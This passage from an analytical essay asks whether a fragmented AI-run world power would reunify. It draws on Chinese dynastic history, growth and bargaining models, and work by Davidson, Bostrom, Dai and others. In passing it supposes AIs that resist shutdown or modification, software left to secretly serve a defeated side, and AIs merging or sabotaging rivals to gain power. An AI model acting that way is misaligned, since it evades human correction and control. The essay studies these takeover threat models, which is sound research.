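Administrative methods are the condition that AI would satisfy most easily. The northern dynasties needed about a century after 485 to build enough strength from registers and land allotments to conquer the south. A successor to an AI power could copy its whole administration into captured territory in days. Each conquest would then strengthen the winner almost at once, which rarely happened in China. However, the losing side could erase its records or leave behind software that secretly continued to serve it. The shared administration would speed up consolidation, but it wouldn't determine who won, because all the successors would inherit it.

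### Outgrowing the rest

A successor might not need to conquer anyone. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), argues that advanced AI could make growth accelerate, because output can buy more AI labor, which produces more output. If each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, output follows:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose that two successors do not trade or share technology, and that they start with outputs of 60 and 40, growing at 6% and 4% a year (invented figures, with *k* = 0.001):

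| Years after the break-up | Larger successor | Smaller successor | Larger one's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the share would have stayed at 60%. (The formula reaches infinity soon after the last row, so real growth would have to slow before then.)

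Trade increases the share of world output a successor would need to pull ahead, because economies that trade with each other grow as a bloc. A successor with 40% of output would fall behind two others with 30% each if those two traded freely. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring it above half. Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs, but a leader whose economy could double within a year might accept a brief loss.

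Davidson is more convinced by the objection that countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. After a break-up, the successors would already have the old technology, so a leader could hide only what it discovered later. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, a commenter replies that secrets would be easier to keep once no humans knew them, because a data center staffed by AI has no human employees for a foreign government to recruit. That is a fair point about human spies, but successors of one power would know one another's software unusually well, which might help them break in.

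A bloc that outgrows its rivals also sets a precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal members form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or that a single country's government could stop its own regions from splitting off. Neither answer is reassuring after a break-up, because the old power has just failed to hold itself together.

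Increasing returns could favor large successors even if growth did not accelerate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, points out in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that large companies have an advantage in many industries. Copies of one AGI could each run a much larger part of the economy than a company does now, because they would be easier to coordinate than people. They could do this without goals of their own, by all obeying one person. If Dai is right, the most efficient size for a state could be the whole world. But the old power was that size and still broke up, so coordinating it must have been at least somewhat difficult.

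Bostrom also appeals to a long trend towards political integration. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes polities that have grown larger and fewer since the Stone Age, although decolonization has recently created many small ones. The trend is weak evidence that a broken-up power would reunify, because Western Europe stayed divided for some fifteen centuries while the trend continued elsewhere.

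### A decisive military lead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how one power might take over a world that has several superintelligent powers. His main answer is a second breakthrough, such as a much better kind of AI or a new weapon. If two rival powers do research thousands of times faster than humans, a lead of a few days could be enough for one to develop and use the new technology before the other catches up. Bostrom adds that this fails if espionage speeds up as much as research does.

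The argument would be stronger if the sole power broke up early, because a few decades of rule might leave many discoveries unmade. If it broke up after discovering nearly everything, its successors would have no second breakthrough to race for, and reunification would have to come from greater resources or better organization.

Even a large lead might not be decisive against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a dispute over this. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle the matter in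 advance, but note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Digital minds may also fear retaliation less than people do. Bostrom argues that a threat to kill nine-tenths of a population is a poor deterrent if backups can replace the dead. But the backups would need chips and power to run on, so a threat to destroy those could still deter an attack.

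### Merger by treaty

Successors that expected a destructive war would have a reason to negotiate. Suppose two of them dispute resources worth 100, war would destroy 40, and the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning everything left. On average, the stronger side would gain 42 from war and the weaker side 18, so both would do better under a peaceful split of 70 and 30.

The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. If war would destroy 20 of the 100 at stake and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Rendall and colleagues consider such disagreement likely because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and because each side might have secretly hacked the other.

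AI systems might be able to guarantee their agreements in ways that human rulers, including rival Chinese generals, could not. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai suggests that two AI systems could merge into one agent by combining their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. In the example above, the merged agent might give the stronger side's goals a weight of 0.7 and the weaker side's 0.3.

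Real AI systems, however, may have no explicit utility function to combine. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), one contributor doubts that cooperation is easy even with a near-copy of oneself. Dai replies that two AIs could jointly build a successor AI that both trusted. An AI that lets its owners shut it down or change it also cannot easily merge with one that does not, so powers left under human rulers after a breakup might find it harder to merge than independent AIs would.

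Bostrom finds three general obstacles to treaties between AI powers: checking that the parties comply, punishing those that do not, and dividing the gains. Better inspection would make compliance easier to check, but better concealment would make it harder. To punish violations, the parties could jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them. Such an agency would in effect be a new singleton, so a treaty between equals could restore unity without conquest. Dividing the gains could be harder for AIs than for people, because an AI might bind itself irrevocably to refuse any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gain. If two AIs did this, they could not agree. Bostrom nevertheless sees no clear reason why bargaining should long delay an agreement that the parties would eventually reach.

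A treaty could also make division permanent. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes two countries that agree to build all their military and police AI to obey a treaty. To be sure of the goals of the other's systems, each country would need to inspect them using much better methods of interpreting neural networks than exist now. If that worked, the border could last as long as the constitution of a world government.

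### Deterrence, defense and distance

Successors of nearly equal strength might stop one another from pulling ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. A state that saw a rival approaching a monopoly would disable the rival's AI project, because the state would be in danger whether the rival controlled the resulting AI or lost control of it. The threat of such sabotage could keep the successors divided where one would otherwise outgrow the others and end the division.

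Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect such deterrence to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. They also warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if projects grew resistant to hacking and other sabotage, since missile strikes would be the only threat left. Deterrence between successors could therefore keep them divided for a time and later lead to mutual destruction.

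Defense could also become so much easier than attack that even a strong successor could not conquer a weak one. A higher *d* represents this in the formula from Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' simulation. At *d* = 9, a state with three times its rival's output wins only 7.5% of wars. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially between star systems.

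Space could favor either unity or division, depending on when the successors reached it. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on Earth, so far more is available in space. Davidson argues that a country with 90% of world output could claim a similar share of the solar system and so make a temporary lead permanent. Without new territory, the country would eventually run out of things to discover, and its rivals would catch up. But if several equal successors settled different stars before any of them gained such a lead, and each could defend its own, none could reunite the whole. Bostrom mentions a drawback of this second path. According to a model by Hanson, a race to colonize space without a singleton would use up much of what the colonists were competing for.

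*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) raises a more basic objection to consolidation: it rejects the idea that AI will merge into a single giant mind. That may be right, but reunification does not require one mind. Many different AI systems could live under one government, as some fifty million people did in the Tang empire.

### A two-state model

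A simple model separates how often unity returns from how long it lasts. Suppose that a united region breaks up at a constant rate *h* per year and a divided one reunites at a rate *g*. If *U* is the chance that the region is united, then:

d*U*/d*t* = *g*(1 − *U*) − *hU*

In the long run, *U* settles at *g*/(*g* + *h*). Unity lasts 1/*h* years on average, and division lasts 1/*g*. Ko and colleagues count China as united 56% of the time, which would make *g* about 1.27 times *h* (0.56/0.44). The other two counts, 54% and 67%, give ratios of about 1.2 and 2.

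One country's history is a poor basis for estimating the rate of either break-up or reunification. China's two long divisions lasted roughly 730 years in all and ended in two reunifications, a rate of about 0.27% a year. With only two events, the true rate could easily lie between 0.03% and 1%. The rates also changed, since no long division followed the Mongol conquest. If AI made both break-up and reunification a hundred times faster, the ratio between their rates would stay the same, and the region would be united for the same share of the time.

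The long-run share matters only if every unification can fail. Suppose instead that each has a probability *p* of being permanent. It would then take an average of 1/*p* unifications to reach a permanent one, or ten if *p* is 10%. If divisions last 100 years and temporary unions 127 years on average, a permanent union would eventually form, with an expected wait of about 2,140 years. Repeated collapse could therefore still end in a lasting order. The technologies that MacAskill expects to stabilize a regime would raise *p*, and a later unifier could study the records of earlier failures.

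Division can become permanent too, through secure borders, an enforced treaty or destruction. If each division has a probability *q* of never ending in reunification, the chance that a newly divided region finally reaches permanent unity is:

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

| Chance that a division is final (*q*) | Chance of permanent unity in the end, if *p* = 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 83% |
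| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 19% |

This formula contains neither *g* nor *h*. How quickly the pieces reunite affects how long the process takes, but the final result depends on whether unity or division is more likely to become irreversible.

The value of *p* is unknown and may be zero. Suppose an observer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. After ten unifications have failed, the chance that permanence is possible drops from 50% to about 10%. All the unified dynasties of imperial China fell, which suggests a low *p* for farming empires. If a sole AI power had just broken up, there would be only one failure from which to estimate *p* for AI powers.

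### What division would offer people

Competition among AI powers might protect people if the powers needed laws to deal with one another. Hanson compares humans in such a world to retirees choosing a country to live in, who have few skills to sell and mainly need their property respected. If the AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human savings, they would have a reason to uphold those laws. Dai objects that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves, so the protection would disappear. On this argument, division among the AIs helps people only if the AIs cannot easily negotiate it away.

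Even then, division would not guarantee people a good life. Bostrom expects cheap copying to push wages below what a human needs to live, so people would depend on capital or public support. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an openly speculative essay on worlds with many lasting AI powers, leaves open whether human values would survive there, which it treats as depending partly on how well people had aligned the AIs.
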